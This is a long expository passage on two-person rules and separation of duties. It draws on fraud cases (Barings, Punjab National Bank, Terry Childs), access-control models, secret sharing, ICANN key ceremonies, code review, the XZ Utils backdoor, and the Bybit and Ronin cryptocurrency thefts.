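The concealed losses at Barings exceeded £20 million by the end of 1993 and £200 million by the end of 1994, then reached £827 million within two months. Kenneth Clarke, the British finance minister, gave these figures to Parliament in July 1995 (Hansard, 1995). Closing the remaining positions raised the total to £927 million, more than twice the bank's recorded capital of about £350 million.

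In August 1994, Barings' internal auditors reviewed the Singapore office and recommended that Leeson, as a trader, should not be responsible for the back office. Management did not carry out the recommendation. The losses were £20 million in December 1993 and £200 million in December 1994, so at the time of the review they were probably somewhere in between. If an independent head of settlement had discovered them that autumn, the loss would have been very serious, but the bank could probably have survived it.

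To separate the duties, Barings needed someone who reported to a different superior and received the exchange's statements directly. Appointing another person would not have been enough, because the back office presumably already had staff besides Leeson, and he was in charge of them. A clerk who settles his own manager's trades must either accept the manager's explanations or challenge the person who controls his career.

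Managers in London could also have caught the losses, because they sent most of the money that covered them. They did not independently check the requests for money or match them to known trades. They generally believed that Barings was lending the money to clients, but the loans came to more than £300 million and the clients had put up only about £31 million as collateral. The managers also did not question how a supposedly low-risk business could make such large profits. Barings's draft accounts for 1994 showed a profit of £102 million but left out £185 million of losses from that year alone.

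Dividing responsibility for Leeson also weakened his supervision, since separating duties helps only if each duty is clearly assigned to someone. He reported to several managers through different lines, and according to Clarke, nobody at Barings accepted responsibility for his activities throughout 1994. This resembles the shirking that Sagan described among guards.

Outside auditors did not make up for these failures. Coopers & Lybrand in Singapore, which audited the subsidiary for 1994, considered its controls satisfactory. An English court later found that Deloitte & Touche, the auditors for the two previous years, had been negligent. According to *Barings Plc (In Liquidation) v Coopers & Lybrand (2003)*, a summary of the judgment by the barristers at Maitland Chambers, Deloitte & Touche was not liable for losses after April 1994, and the court reduced the damages because the company was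 partly at fault.

The British inquiry could not establish whether Leeson had acted alone. Legal obstacles kept it from seeing some of the documents in Singapore, and Leeson declined to cooperate. But even if somebody helped him, the defector threshold was one, because Leeson had all the powers that the concealment required inside the subsidiary and London did not check what he sent.

### Punjab National Bank: a check that stopped at the message

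In February 2018 Punjab National Bank, a large state-owned bank in India, disclosed about $1.8 billion of fraudulent transactions at one branch in Mumbai. The branch had issued guarantees, known as letters of undertaking, for companies in the diamond trade. Overseas branches of other Indian banks lent the companies money because the guarantees committed Punjab National Bank to repay it.

The guarantees went out over SWIFT, the network that banks use to send one another payment instructions. A maker-checker rule required one employee to enter each SWIFT message and another to approve it. In its complaint to India's Central Bureau of Investigation, the bank accused a deputy manager and a junior employee of sending the messages without recording the guarantees in its main ledger. The two may have defeated the rule together, with one entering the messages and the other approving them, or one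 of them may have done it alone using the other's password.

The more serious weakness was that the bank had not connected its SWIFT terminal to its ledger. The ledger showed no debt, but a routine comparison of the two would have revealed the guarantees, whether one person or two had sent them. The deputy manager had held the same post for about seven years. After he retired, the companies asked for new guarantees, and his successors demanded cash as security. When the companies replied that they had not needed to provide any before, the branch began to investigate the old transactions. India's central bank later ordered banks to link the two systems.

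### How often fraudsters work together

These cases show how a rule can fail, but not how common collusion is. The largest set of figures comes from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), whose members investigate people who defraud their own employers. Its *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The previous edition, *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024), covers 1,921.

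| Number of perpetrators | Share of cases, 2024 edition | Share of cases, 2026 edition | Median loss, 2024 edition | Median loss, 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46% | 51% | $75,000 | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | 18% | $135,000 | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 36% | 31% | $329,000 | $324,000 |

Between the two editions, the share of cases with more than one perpetrator fell from 54 to 49 percent, and the whole decline was in groups of three or more. The median loss from lone perpetrators fell by about a quarter, while the median for the largest groups hardly changed. These changes are weak evidence of a trend, because different examiners respond each time and report on different employers.

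Geography may explain part of the decline. In the 2026 edition, the share of cases that involved collusion ranged from 33 to 72 percent across regions, and was highest in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia and lowest in Western Europe and in the United States and Canada. The United States and Canada supplied 38 percent of the cases in the 2024 edition and 43 percent in the 2026 edition. That shift would have lowered the worldwide share somewhat even if each region's share had stayed the same.

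The regional differences may reflect the type of fraud more than employees' willingness to conspire. Corruption appeared in 67 percent of the southern Asian cases, compared with 45 percent worldwide, and it includes bribery, which requires at least two people. The southern Asian figure is also based on only 145 cases, 122 of them from India.

Inside an organization, the protection a two-person rule gives depends as much on who the accomplice is as on how many people are involved. Other employees made up 48 percent of the accomplices in the 2026 edition, vendors 29 percent, customers 11 percent and others 12 percent. If each collusive case involved only one kind of accomplice, about a quarter of all frauds involved two or more employees of the same organization. In many of the other collusive cases, a single employee could have worked with an outsider, for example by approving a supplier's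 inflated bills in return for a share of the money. A maker-checker rule might still have stopped such a fraud, because the supplier could not provide the second internal signature.

Even a quarter is well above the 10 percent in the 1990 study by Hoffman and colleagues, although that sample was small and contained different crimes. Given the survey, a conspiracy of employees is hard to dismiss as a remote possibility.

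### Why 49 percent is not a failure rate

The survey does not show how often two-person rules fail, even though about half of the frauds in it involved two or more people. It includes only detected frauds, and a failure rate would also require the number of people who considered stealing but gave up because they could not do it alone. Nobody has counted them.

A high share of collusion among detected frauds can be a sign that a two-person rule is working. Suppose that 100 employees at firms with a strict two-person rule would each like to steal. Ninety give up because they have no partner, and ten find one and go ahead. The rule has prevented nine thefts out of ten, but a survey of detected cases would put the share involving collusion at 100 percent. At firms with no such rule, all 100 might steal alone, and the share would be zero.

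The survey also doesn't show how many employers had a two-person rule, because the 18 controls it covers, which include surprise audits, hotlines and codes of conduct, don't include dual control or separation of duties. Examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main weakness in a third of the cases, and the overriding of existing controls in another 19 percent. Some of the groups in the survey therefore probably had no two-person rule to defeat, and any one member may have been able to commit the fraud alone.

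ACFE's case selection probably inflates the share of collusion further. ACFE asks each examiner to describe the largest case they investigated during the period, and collusive frauds tend to be larger. If only one fraud in five involved collusion, and every collusive fraud was larger than every lone one, an examiner who had investigated five cases would report a collusive one about two times out of three, since the chance that all five were lone frauds is 0.8^5, or 33 percent.

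The real bias must be smaller than that because the losses overlap. A quarter of the lone perpetrators caused losses of $250,000 or more, while a quarter of the groups of three or more caused losses of $65,000 or less. But many examiners had many cases to choose from, and 29 percent had investigated more than 20 in the previous two years. The same selection raises the median losses, which describe examiners' largest cases rather than typical frauds. Both editions used this method, so it does not explain the change between them.

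Detection could distort the figures in either direction. A larger group has more members who might boast, quarrel or confess, but also more who can falsify records and reassure auditors. If collusive frauds were twice as likely as lone ones to reach the survey, a reported share of 49 percent would correspond to a true share of about a third. If they were half as likely, the true share would be about two-thirds.

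### Why collusive frauds cost more

In the 2026 edition, the median loss from groups of three or more was almost six times that from lone perpetrators. ACFE plausibly suggests that this is partly because people who work together can get around controls more easily.

Seniority could produce the same pattern. The median loss was $475,000 when the perpetrator was an owner or executive, $125,000 for managers and about $50,000 for other employees. Executives have access to larger sums and can order subordinates to help them. A fraud led by an executive might therefore involve more people and more money, even if no control made the extra people necessary.

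Losses also vary with the type of fraud. The median loss from falsified financial statements was $1 million, compared with $100,000 for the theft or misuse of an employer's assets, and more than half of the falsification cases involved several perpetrators. Falsifying a company's accounts is likely to require help from several departments, and the sums are large because they describe a whole business. ACFE gives separate medians for each of these factors, so isolating the effect of collusion would require comparing lone and joint frauds of the same type by people of the same rank.

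One comparison in the survey suggests that defeating internal controls does not explain most of the difference. If it did, collusion among employees should cause especially large losses, because colleagues can supply each other's signatures. But the median loss was lowest, at $200,000, when the accomplices were other employees, compared with $240,000 when they were vendors and $372,000 when they were customers. Large contracts may explain the higher figures for outsiders, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

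### Finding the people who collude

Employers have little chance of screening these people out before hiring them. In the 2026 edition, 88 percent of perpetrators had never faced a fraud charge. Employers had run background checks on 64 percent of them, and 88 percent of those checks found nothing wrong.

Examiners reported financial difficulties in 29 percent of perpetrators, but an employer cannot tell how useful this warning sign is without knowing how many honest colleagues were also short of money. According to Pedersen, a representative of TransUnion, which sells credit reports, told Oregon legislators in 2010 that the company had no research showing a statistical link between a person's credit report and the likelihood of committing fraud. The most common warning sign, living beyond one's means, appeared in 39 percent of perpetrators, but it often becomes visible only after the stealing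 has begun.

Colleagues are more useful once a fraud is under way. Tips revealed 43 percent of the frauds, nearly three times as many as the next most common method, and employees supplied more than half of the tips. Two conspirators who can provide both required signatures therefore still have to deceive or silence the people around them. Even so, the typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

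Employers can also expose collusion by breaking up the pair. If an employer moves staff between jobs or makes them take holidays, a replacement does their work and may find what they have been hiding, as the deputy manager's successors did in Mumbai. Only 27 percent of the organizations in the 2026 edition had such a policy. Their median loss was $65,000, against $128,000 for the others, and they detected frauds after a median of 8 months instead of 12. Organizations with at least 100 employees were four times as likely as smaller ones to have the policy and also more likely to have each of the other controls in the survey, so other differences between the employers may explain part of the gap.

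## Separation of duties in computer systems

A bank can rotate staff between jobs only if someone else can do each job. Nobody else could do the job of Terry Childs, the San Francisco administrator who withheld the city's network passwords in 2008. *P. v. Childs* (2013), the California Court of Appeal decision that upheld his conviction, explains how he came to be the only person who had them.

### One administrator in San Francisco

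Childs, the city's principal network engineer, built the network from 2005 on, and by 2008 it linked more than 65 departments. At first he shared control of it. His assistant, Glacier Ybanez, had the password, and other engineers could read the configurations, the instructions that the network's devices need to run. Ybanez then spent many months on other work. When he returned in the spring of 2007, the passwords had changed and the backup configurations were gone from the shared server. Childs refused to give him access because he feared that Ybanez would give the passwords to management if pressed. Ybanez replied that he would, since the passwords did not belong to him.

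Their manager, Herbert Tong, found out that May. He knew the city now depended on one man, but he was under pressure to finish the network and feared Childs would work less if confronted. When Childs took extended time off, he gave Tong a sealed envelope that he said contained the passwords. Tong handed it back unopened to prove he had not used them, so he never learned whether they worked.

Childs also made himself hard to replace. He kept the core devices' configurations only in volatile memory, so a power cut or an attempt to reset the password would have erased them. At two sites, he installed modems that let him into the network without leaving a record. When layoffs threatened in May 2008, he told a coworker that he had "the keys to the kingdom", a remark he later described as a joke about his skill.

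The city did apply a kind of two-person rule to Childs. He had concealed felony convictions and balked at the background check for the police network, so Ybanez, who had passed it, escorted him whenever he worked there. Ybanez understood networks, but without the password he could not inspect or undo what Childs had set up. He therefore did not meet the Air Force's condition that a partner be able to detect a wrong act.

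On 9 July the managers told Childs that he was being reassigned, and he gave them false passwords. Police arrested him three days later, and on 21 July he gave the real passwords to the mayor. Pedersen's account overstates the damage. According to the California Court of Appeal, the network kept running throughout the 12 days. But nobody could repair it, change it or connect new departments, and the city had to put off maintenance on a building's power supply for fear of wiping the configurations. The city spent $646,000 on consultants and $220,000 on staff time. A court sentenced Childs to four years and ordered him to repay almost $1.5 million.

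Childs told the jury that he had been protecting the network from managers who were lax about security. His conduct undercut that defense, but sharing a password does carry a risk, because each new holder could misuse it. If Ybanez had kept the password, the city would have had a 1-of-2 rule. Locking the city out would have taken both men, but either could still have wrecked the network alone. The city has since given several engineers access, so one engineer can no longer lock it out, but any of them could still wreck the network.

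Respondents to a 2017 survey knew or suspected that insiders had caused 20 percent of electronic crimes, according to the *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* by Gardner, Horneman and colleagues (2021). To reduce insider crime, an organization has to divide what its users and administrators can do.

### From two keys to roles

In 1975 the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight principles for protecting information in computers. One of them, separation of privilege, holds that a mechanism needing two keys is safer than one needing only one. If different people, organizations or programs hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the mechanism. Saltzer and Schroeder credited Roger Needham with pointing out in 1973 that this applied to computers.

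They also explained why it is hard to tell who can do what. Someone who isn't on a file's permission list may still be able to gain access if he can change the list, or change who may change it, and so on. Reading the list is therefore not enough to find out who can open the file.

Businesses needed more specific controls than a two-key rule. In April 1987, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that security research had focused on the military's need for secrecy and neglected the commercial need for correct records. They proposed a policy based on separation of duties, "well-formed transactions" and an audit trail, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

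Under their model, an employee can change the accounts only by running programs that someone has certified to keep the books consistent, such as a payment program that reduces the cash balance and the debt to a supplier by the same amount. The person who certifies a program may not run it. The computer holds a list of which user may run which program on which data, and a security officer checks that the list divides sensitive tasks among different people.

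This arrangement is static, because the officer settles in advance who may do what. Sandhu (1990) proposed a dynamic version in *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*. In his example, a clerk prepares a voucher for a payment, a supervisor approves it, and a second clerk issues the check. Any clerk may prepare some vouchers and issue checks for others, but no clerk may do both for the same voucher. Clark and Wilson thought this so difficult to enforce that it should be optional at most. Sandhu's solution stores on each voucher the name of everyone who has handled it. If Tom prepared the voucher and Dick approved it, the computer will not let Tom issue the check.

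Sandhu wrote that a fraud would then take two clerks and a supervisor, but three people is the maximum. If the second clerk issues a check for any voucher that carries an approval, the first clerk and the supervisor can commit the fraud without his knowledge. A forged invoice may deceive the supervisor too, as it may under the maker-checker rule.

Sandhu also worried that staff would evade a system that kept them from working. He therefore let a supervisor fill in for a clerk over lunch and prepare a voucher. If no other supervisor was free to approve it, the clerk could return and sign as its preparer, and the first supervisor could then approve it. This is convenient, but if the clerk signs without reading the voucher, the supervisor has in effect both prepared and approved it, which are two of the three steps.

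Most organizations now grant permissions through roles. *Role-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues, 1996) sets out this approach, called role-based access control, in which an administrator attaches permissions to a role such as "billing clerk" and then assigns people to the role. Ferraiolo et al. (2001) proposed a common standard, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that an American standards body adopted one in 2004.

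The proposal defines separation of duties using a set of roles R and a number n, which is at least 2. Under a static rule, no user may be assigned n or more of the roles in R. For example, if R contains requester, approver and payer and n is 2, nobody may hold more than one of them. If n is 3, someone may hold two but not all three. Under a dynamic rule, a user may hold all the roles but may not activate n or more of them in one session. This is weaker than Sandhu's version because an employee could request a purchase, log out, then log back in and approve it, unless the computer also checks who requested that purchase.

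### One person with two accounts

Suppose a company buys equipment in three steps under the strict static rule. Alice requests purchases, Ben approves them and Carol pays. Alice invents an order from a supplier she secretly owns. Her regular account cannot approve it, but she also has a temporary account with the approver role. IT gave it to her last year when she covered for an absent manager, and forgot to delete it.

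| Step | Account the computer records | Person at the keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Request | alice | Alice |
| Approve | temp-manager | Alice |
| Pay | carol | Carol |

Each account holds one role, so the computer detects no violation. Even a check of the order's history would show three different names. Carol sees a properly approved order and pays it, so one defector can commit the theft by deceiving only her.

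Ferraiolo et al. define a user as a human being, and their rules give the intended protection only if each person has a single account. Microsoft's *Why administrative passwords will never be like nuclear missile launchers* makes the same point about a login screen with two password fields, which one person could fill in if he knew both passwords. One person could also insert two smartcards, but he could not turn both missile officers' keys because they are too far apart.

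The company could check its accounts against its staff list and close any that do not belong to exactly one current employee. That would catch Alice's spare account, but not her use of a password borrowed from Ben. The company would also have to watch the administrator who creates accounts, since he could make himself a second one or give his own account another role. Unless creating accounts and assigning roles also takes two people, the threshold for the whole purchasing system is one.

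Even two real people achieve little if the second approves the wrong thing, such as a login instead of the changes made after it. In a mailing-list discussion titled *two-person login?*, a contributor criticized a system in which Joe logs in with Jane's help and Jane then leaves, with no control over what Joe does next. The contributor suggested requiring two signatures on the change itself, as companies do for purchase orders.

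Some writers argued that when programs make the decisions, a single program could prepare, approve and issue a payment, provided that its programmer did not use it. Sandhu disagreed and wanted three separate programs, with a rule that no single programmer may modify all three, because whoever writes the approval program in effect approves every payment.

### Splitting a secret

When software counts approvals, the rule depends on the trustworthiness of the people who can alter that software. Cryptography can enforce a k-of-n rule without such software. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret into n shares so that any k of them recover it and fewer than k reveal nothing about it.

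The simplest case uses a straight line. Suppose that the secret is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The person who sets up the scheme picks a random slope, say 4, which gives the line

y = 7 + 4x.

The secret is the height of the line at x = 0. Alice receives the point (1, 11), Ben receives (2, 15) and Carol receives (3, 19). Two points determine a line, so any two of them can find the secret. For example, the line rises by 8 over the two steps from Alice's point to Carol's, or 4 per step. The secret is one step back from Alice's point, at 11 − 4 = 7.

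Alice alone cannot do this, because lines of every slope pass through her point. A slope of 1 would make the secret 10, and a slope of 9 would make it 2. To ensure that her share tells her nothing about the secret, Shamir's method uses remainders after division by a prime. With the prime 31, the secret and the slope can each be any whole number from 0 to 30, and the count returns to 0 after 30. Each of the 31 possible secrets then fits Alice's point with exactly one slope. Since the slope was random, her share gives her no reason to prefer any secret to another. Real systems use far larger primes. For a rule that needs three people, the method replaces the line with a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher values of k use higher-degree curves.

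Secret sharing improves on the split codes for nuclear weapons, where each technician's part left him far fewer combinations to try. But it protects the secret only while the secret is split. The person who creates the shares has seen the whole secret, and if Alice and Ben combine their shares on Alice's laptop, she can keep a copy and use it alone the next time. Organizations therefore often combine shares inside a sealed device that uses the secret without displaying it. Multi-signature cryptocurrency wallets avoid the problem by having each person sign with a separate key.

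### The keys to the root of the domain system

The best-known use of secret sharing protects the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. A computer can check that an address is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures that begins with a single root key. Someone who stole this key could forge an address for any name, but would still have to get the forgery to the victims.

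ICANN, the nonprofit that coordinates the system, keeps the root key in tamper-resistant devices at one site in California and another in Virginia. When it set up the arrangement in 2010, it appointed 21 trusted people from the internet community. Each site has seven officers, and at least three of them must take part in a ceremony to operate the key. The other seven hold shares for recovering the key from a backup if the devices are lost. Recovery takes five of them, the number Pedersen also gives.

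| Act | Rule | People needed to act | People needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate the key at one site | 3-of-7 | 3 | 5 |
| Recover the key from backup | 5-of-7 | 5 | 3 |

The difference makes sense. The ceremony rule must tolerate absences because ICANN holds ceremonies about four times a year and the officers have to travel to them. Recovery should almost never happen, and it is more dangerous because it could put the key into a new device.

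The officers' smartcards stay at the site in safe-deposit boxes. The officers hold the metal keys to the boxes, while ICANN's staff control the doors and the safes. In February 2020 a faulty lock on a safe delayed a ceremony for several days until a locksmith drilled the safe open. Staff willing to break locks could therefore reach the cards without the officers, though they could hardly avoid leaving traces. That April the pandemic kept officers from travelling, and some of them sent their box keys to ICANN's staff and followed the ceremony by video. ICANN then held everything that the rule normally divides between its staff and the officers. It produced nine months of signatures instead of the usual three, so that it would not soon have to repeat the arrangement.

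### Doing everything twice

Splitting a key works for a rare and well-defined act, but administrators make many different changes every day. *Two-Person Control Administration*, by Potter, Bellovin and Nieh, describes a system they built to check such changes, called ISE-T ("I See Everything Twice"). Two administrators receive the same task, and each carries it out in a private copy of the computer's files. When both have finished, the software compares the files they changed. It applies the changes to the real computer only if they match, and otherwise shows both administrators the differences.

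To test the comparison, Potter and colleagues recruited nine experienced computer users and gave each 11 tasks. Each person worked alone on a separate virtual machine, and the researchers compared the results afterwards. Ten of the tasks were ordinary, such as installing a program, renaming the machine or changing the time of a scheduled job. In the last task, each participant had to create a backdoor (a hidden way of getting full control of the machine) anywhere they liked.

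No two participants created the same backdoor, so the software would have caught any of the 36 possible pairs. This test was harder than the case the system is mainly meant for, in which only one administrator is malicious. In that case the other administrator adds no backdoor, and the difference is obvious.

Honest administrators' changes often failed to match as well. The summary of results lists eight of the ten ordinary tasks as equivalent, but the detailed account describes differences in two of those eight, which leaves six on which everyone's changes agreed. In one of the other four, installing a program for remote logins produced a different random key on every machine. In another, participants edited the same settings file in different ways, and some only added a comment. In daily use, administrators would have to sort out such differences together, and a malicious one could use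 those conversations to talk his partner into copying a harmful change.

Repeating a change is still a stronger check than approving one. An approver has to notice what is wrong with a colleague's finished work, and if he is tired, he tends to click "approve" and let the change through. Under ISE-T, an administrator repeats the task from the instructions and doesn't need to suspect anything, because software finds the discrepancy. If he is tired and does the task badly, the change tends to fail.

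Two administrators can easily defeat the system by agreeing on the name, location and contents of a backdoor, because the software will install it if their files are identical. The experiment did not test this, since the participants worked alone. An outsider could also succeed without a defector inside by writing a false instruction that both administrators faithfully carry out.

The comparison also covers only changes. Potter and colleagues open their paper with Robert Hanssen, the FBI agent who spied for Moscow and used his access to FBI computers to check whether he was under suspicion. ISE-T would have done little to stop him, because he could have read the files in his private copy without changing anything. Protecting secrets from administrators requires a second person to be involved before an administrator can read them. The US National Security Agency planned such a rule for its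 1,000 system administrators, and USENIX's *Sysadmins in the Spotlight* compared that rule to ISE-T.

Potter and colleagues admit that the system is too expensive for many businesses. They also offer a cheaper version in which one administrator works alone, the change takes effect at once, and an auditor later compares the record with the task. The prospect of an audit may deter the administrator, but before it takes place he can create backdoors that nobody discovers until later. This version is most useful in an emergency, when only one administrator is available and a second can check the work soon afterwards.

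### How closely reviewers read

Software companies mostly chose approval as their form of two-person rule. In code review, a programmer proposes a change, and at least one colleague reads and approves it before it becomes part of the product. This is probably the most common two-person rule in computing today, although at some companies an AI system now does part of the reading. A shared record shows who wrote each line and who approved it, and the software can block any change that lacks an approval.

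Code reviewers miss many security flaws. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Anne Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to look for security flaws in a small web application. None of them found all the known flaws, and more experienced developers did not necessarily do better. These reviewers knew to look for flaws, and the flaws were ordinary mistakes that nobody had tried to hide. A colleague who trusts the author of a change and reviews it between other tasks would probably do worse against deliberate sabotage.

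Everyday code reviews also serve other purposes. Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird studied code review at Microsoft in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013). Developers said they reviewed code mainly to find defects, but only about one comment in seven concerned a defect. Many of the others suggested ways to make the code tidier or easier to understand. Comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since a reviewer may look for defects and find none.

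A malicious programmer can get bad code past review more easily than a careless one, because he can choose the reviewer and the moment. He can send a long change late on a Friday to a colleague who always approves, or spread the harmful code across several changes that each look innocent. Companies can limit this by assigning reviewers at random and keeping changes short. They also need to cancel an approval whenever the author edits the change afterwards, because otherwise he can add code that nobody else has read.

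Review nevertheless makes an attack harder and riskier. A lone programmer must either recruit the reviewer or write malicious code that looks like honest work, and if anyone finds the code later, the record will show that he wrote it. That risk is less of a deterrent to someone who has never given his real name.

### The patient newcomer

XZ Utils is a set of free file-compression programs included in most versions of Linux. For years a Finnish programmer, Lasse Collin, maintained it almost alone. In late 2021 someone using the name Jia Tan began to send him useful improvements. In the spring of 2022 other accounts, with little or no history elsewhere, complained on the project's mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed him to take on another maintainer. Collin replied that he had struggled with his mental health and that the project was an unpaid hobby. He gave Jia Tan more and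 more responsibility, and by 2023 Jia Tan could accept changes and publish new versions.

In February 2024 Jia Tan published a version of the compression software with a backdoor. On some Linux systems, the backdoor would have let the holder of a secret key run commands through the program that handles remote logins. The harmful code was disguised as test data. The instructions that activated it were in the downloadable package but not in the public record of the source code, so someone who reviewed only that record would not have seen them.

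Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found the backdoor by accident. He noticed that remote logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than usual, traced the delay to XZ Utils and published a warning on 29 March 2024. By then several test versions of Linux had included the new release, but the versions most organizations relied on had not.

Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, or whether the name belonged to one person or a group. The attack needed no defector among the existing staff, because the attacker became an insider by doing more than two years of mostly good work. A background check would have been hard to run on a volunteer whom Collin knew only by email. Once Jia Tan could publish releases, a single defector was enough to carry out the attack.

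Requiring two maintainers to approve every release, and someone else to build the package from the public record, would have made the attack harder. But Collin was overworked because he had no one to share the work with, and the project would have had to find its second reviewer among strangers on the internet. The accounts that pressed him to accept help may well have also belonged to the attacker. If so, the attacker could have used one of them to volunteer as the reviewer.

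## Approvals obtained by deception: the Bybit theft of 2025

On 21 February 2025, three executives at Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange based in Dubai, each approved what looked like a routine transfer between two of the company's own accounts. The approvals were genuine, but they let hackers steal about $1.5 billion. The hackers did not need to recruit an insider or become one, as Jia Tan did by working on XZ Utils for more than two years.

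### Three signatures out of six

Anyone who has a cryptocurrency account's private key, a very long random number, can sign payments from the account. An ordinary account therefore has a defector threshold of one. A multi-signature wallet instead uses a k-of-n rule, in which each of n people holds a different key and at least k of them must sign the same transaction before the wallet pays out.

On Ethereum, the network that held the stolen money, such a wallet is usually a small program that counts signatures. Bybit used one from a company called Safe. It had six authorized signers, according to Curvegrid's *The ByBit Safe{Wallet} Hack* (2025), and required three signatures, according to Rivas, Santos and Sanz's *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (2025).

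The stolen funds were in a cold wallet, whose keys stay offline. Exchanges keep the money they need for daily withdrawals in hot wallets, which are connected to the internet and pay customers automatically. They keep the rest in cold wallets, where people must approve each transfer.

### One transaction on the screen, another in the signature

Each signer viewed the proposed transfer on Safe's web page and approved it on a hardware wallet, a small device that stores the signer's key and produces the signature. The thieves broke into a Safe developer's laptop on 4 February, according to Safe's preliminary findings, which heise online's *Billion-dollar coup* summarizes. They later tampered with the page, planting code that left it working normally for everyone except Bybit.

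Bybit's signers saw the transfer they expected, but the page sent their hardware wallets a different instruction to sign. That instruction would replace the program governing Bybit's wallet with one the thieves had written. After each signature, the page's code restored the original details for the next signer to see. The third signature ended the three-signature rule, because the new program accepted commands only from the thieves. They emptied the wallet within 13 blocks, or about two and a half minutes. In its statement that day, Bybit (2025) said that the attack had "masked the signing interface".

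Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last to sign the transaction, from his home in Singapore. Half an hour later, the chief financial officer phoned to tell him that all the ether, Ethereum's currency, was gone. Zhou described the evening in *A $1.5 billion hack* (2025), a New York Times report reprinted in the Oman Observer. In a livestream summarized by the security firm CertiK, he said he had verified the page's web address but had not checked the transaction on his hardware wallet before signing.

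Checking the request on a hardware wallet, a separate source of information, might not have saved the money. Rivas and colleagues compared the genuine and false requests as such a device might show them, and found that the differences were easy to miss because people cannot read the underlying data. The false instruction was disguised as a transfer, and Bybit had approved a legitimate one of the same unusual type in January. According to Curvegrid, basic models from Ledger, the brand Zhou used, could not display the key details in readable form.

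DL News reported that two security firms, Sygnia and Verichains, traced the malicious code to Safe's systems, and that Sygnia found no break-in at Bybit. Some details remain unknown because the thieves erased their malware and the record of their commands from the developer's laptop. In *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025), the FBI attributed the theft to North Korean hackers it calls TraderTraitor.

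Nobody has shown that any of the signers was a defector. The rule required three approvals, and the thieves got all three from Bybit's executives without needing any of them to defect. Because the signers were deceived, they had no reason to refuse or call for help, unlike the coerced managers at the Northern Bank, who knew they were helping robbers.

### How many approvers are independent

A k-of-n rule's protection against deception depends on how many separate sources of information an attacker has to corrupt, rather than on the number of signatures required. If all the signers rely on the same page, deceiving three of them is no harder than deceiving one. A shared source makes signers likely to fail together, as a shared grievance does with guards.

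Signers usually share some sources of information but not others. Let c be the chance that an attacker corrupts something all the signers rely on, and q the chance that he deceives any one signer separately if he fails to do so. The chance that he deceives all k signers is then

P = c + (1 − c)q^k.

If c and q are both 1 percent, the risk is about 2 percent with one signer and about 1 percent with either three or ten, because extra signers reduce only the second term. To reduce the risk further, the organization has to protect the shared source or give the signers other ways to check.

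Independent information is especially valuable because honest people warn each other. Under a 3-of-6 rule, a transaction is blocked only if four signers refuse. But if one signer sees that it is fraudulent and tells the others, they will probably all stop. Each signer with an independent source of information therefore adds another chance to discover the fraud.

### Five keys and one company

Approvers who are separate in name can also lack independence because one organization controls several keys. Sky Mavis created the Ronin blockchain network for its online game Axie Infinity. Players could move money between Ronin and Ethereum through a "bridge", and each withdrawal needed signatures from five of nine validators, which were computers that each had their own key.

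Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, according to Ronin's *Back to Building*, the network's account of the theft. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organization associated with the game. In November 2021, when the network was overloaded, the Axie DAO gave Sky Mavis permission to sign transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody revoked the permission. In March 2022 hackers tricked one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, and from there obtained all five signatures.

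They took cryptocurrency worth about $540 million. Sky Mavis noticed only six days later, after a user could not withdraw money, Fortune (2022) reported. The company said it did not suspect an insider, and the FBI blamed North Korean hackers. That June, thieves took about $100 million from Harmony's Horizon bridge, which required only two of five keys, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of attacks on bridges.

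After the theft, Sky Mavis said it would require eight of the nine validators. The table shows how many organizations each arrangement would require for a withdrawal, assuming each of the other validators belonged to a different organization.

| Arrangement | Signatures needed | Signatures Sky Mavis could supply | Organizations needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9, as intended | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 5-of-9, on the day of the theft | 5 | 5 | 1 |
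| 8-of-9, with the old permission still in force | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 8-of-9, with the permission revoked | 8 | 4 | 5 |

Even as intended, the rule required approval from only two organizations, not five. Raising k, the number of required approvals, to eight helps, but any two validators can then block a withdrawal, so Sky Mavis could have stopped all withdrawals by itself. Ronin's account mentions a target of 21 validators and a long-term goal of more than 100, but adding validators avoids this trade-off only if other organizations run them.

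An auditor could have found the weakness at Ronin by listing who controlled each key and who had permission to sign for others. The same list would have shown no problem at Bybit, because different people held the keys. To find Bybit's weakness, the auditor would have had to ask how each signer knew what he was signing.

### Separate devices, software and sources

All three signers at Bybit had seen the same false display, so a phone call between them would not have exposed the fraud. Each needed his own way to check what his signature would do.

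The signer could have read the transaction on a device other than the computer showing Safe's page, since malware on a computer can change anything that computer displays. The device would also have needed software from another supplier to translate the instruction into plain language. He could then have compared the result with an amount and destination from Bybit's own records, instead of relying on the link that invited him to sign. Approvals protect against deception only to the extent that the approvers' information is independent, and these checks would have forced the thieves to corrupt several unrelated systems at once.

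Security firms recommended parts of this procedure after the theft. CertiK advised signers to calculate a short code from the transaction on a second device and compare it with the code on the hardware wallet. Curvegrid suggested preparing a transaction in one program and approving it in another, though it sells such a program.

An earlier theft shows why separate devices may not be enough. In October 2024 thieves took about $50 million from Radiant Capital, another cryptocurrency business, after a single malware campaign infected several developers' separate computers. CertiK reports that the thieves got in by posing as a former contractor. As at Bybit, Safe's page showed legitimate transactions while the hardware wallets received malicious ones. Staff had also simulated the transactions and found nothing wrong.

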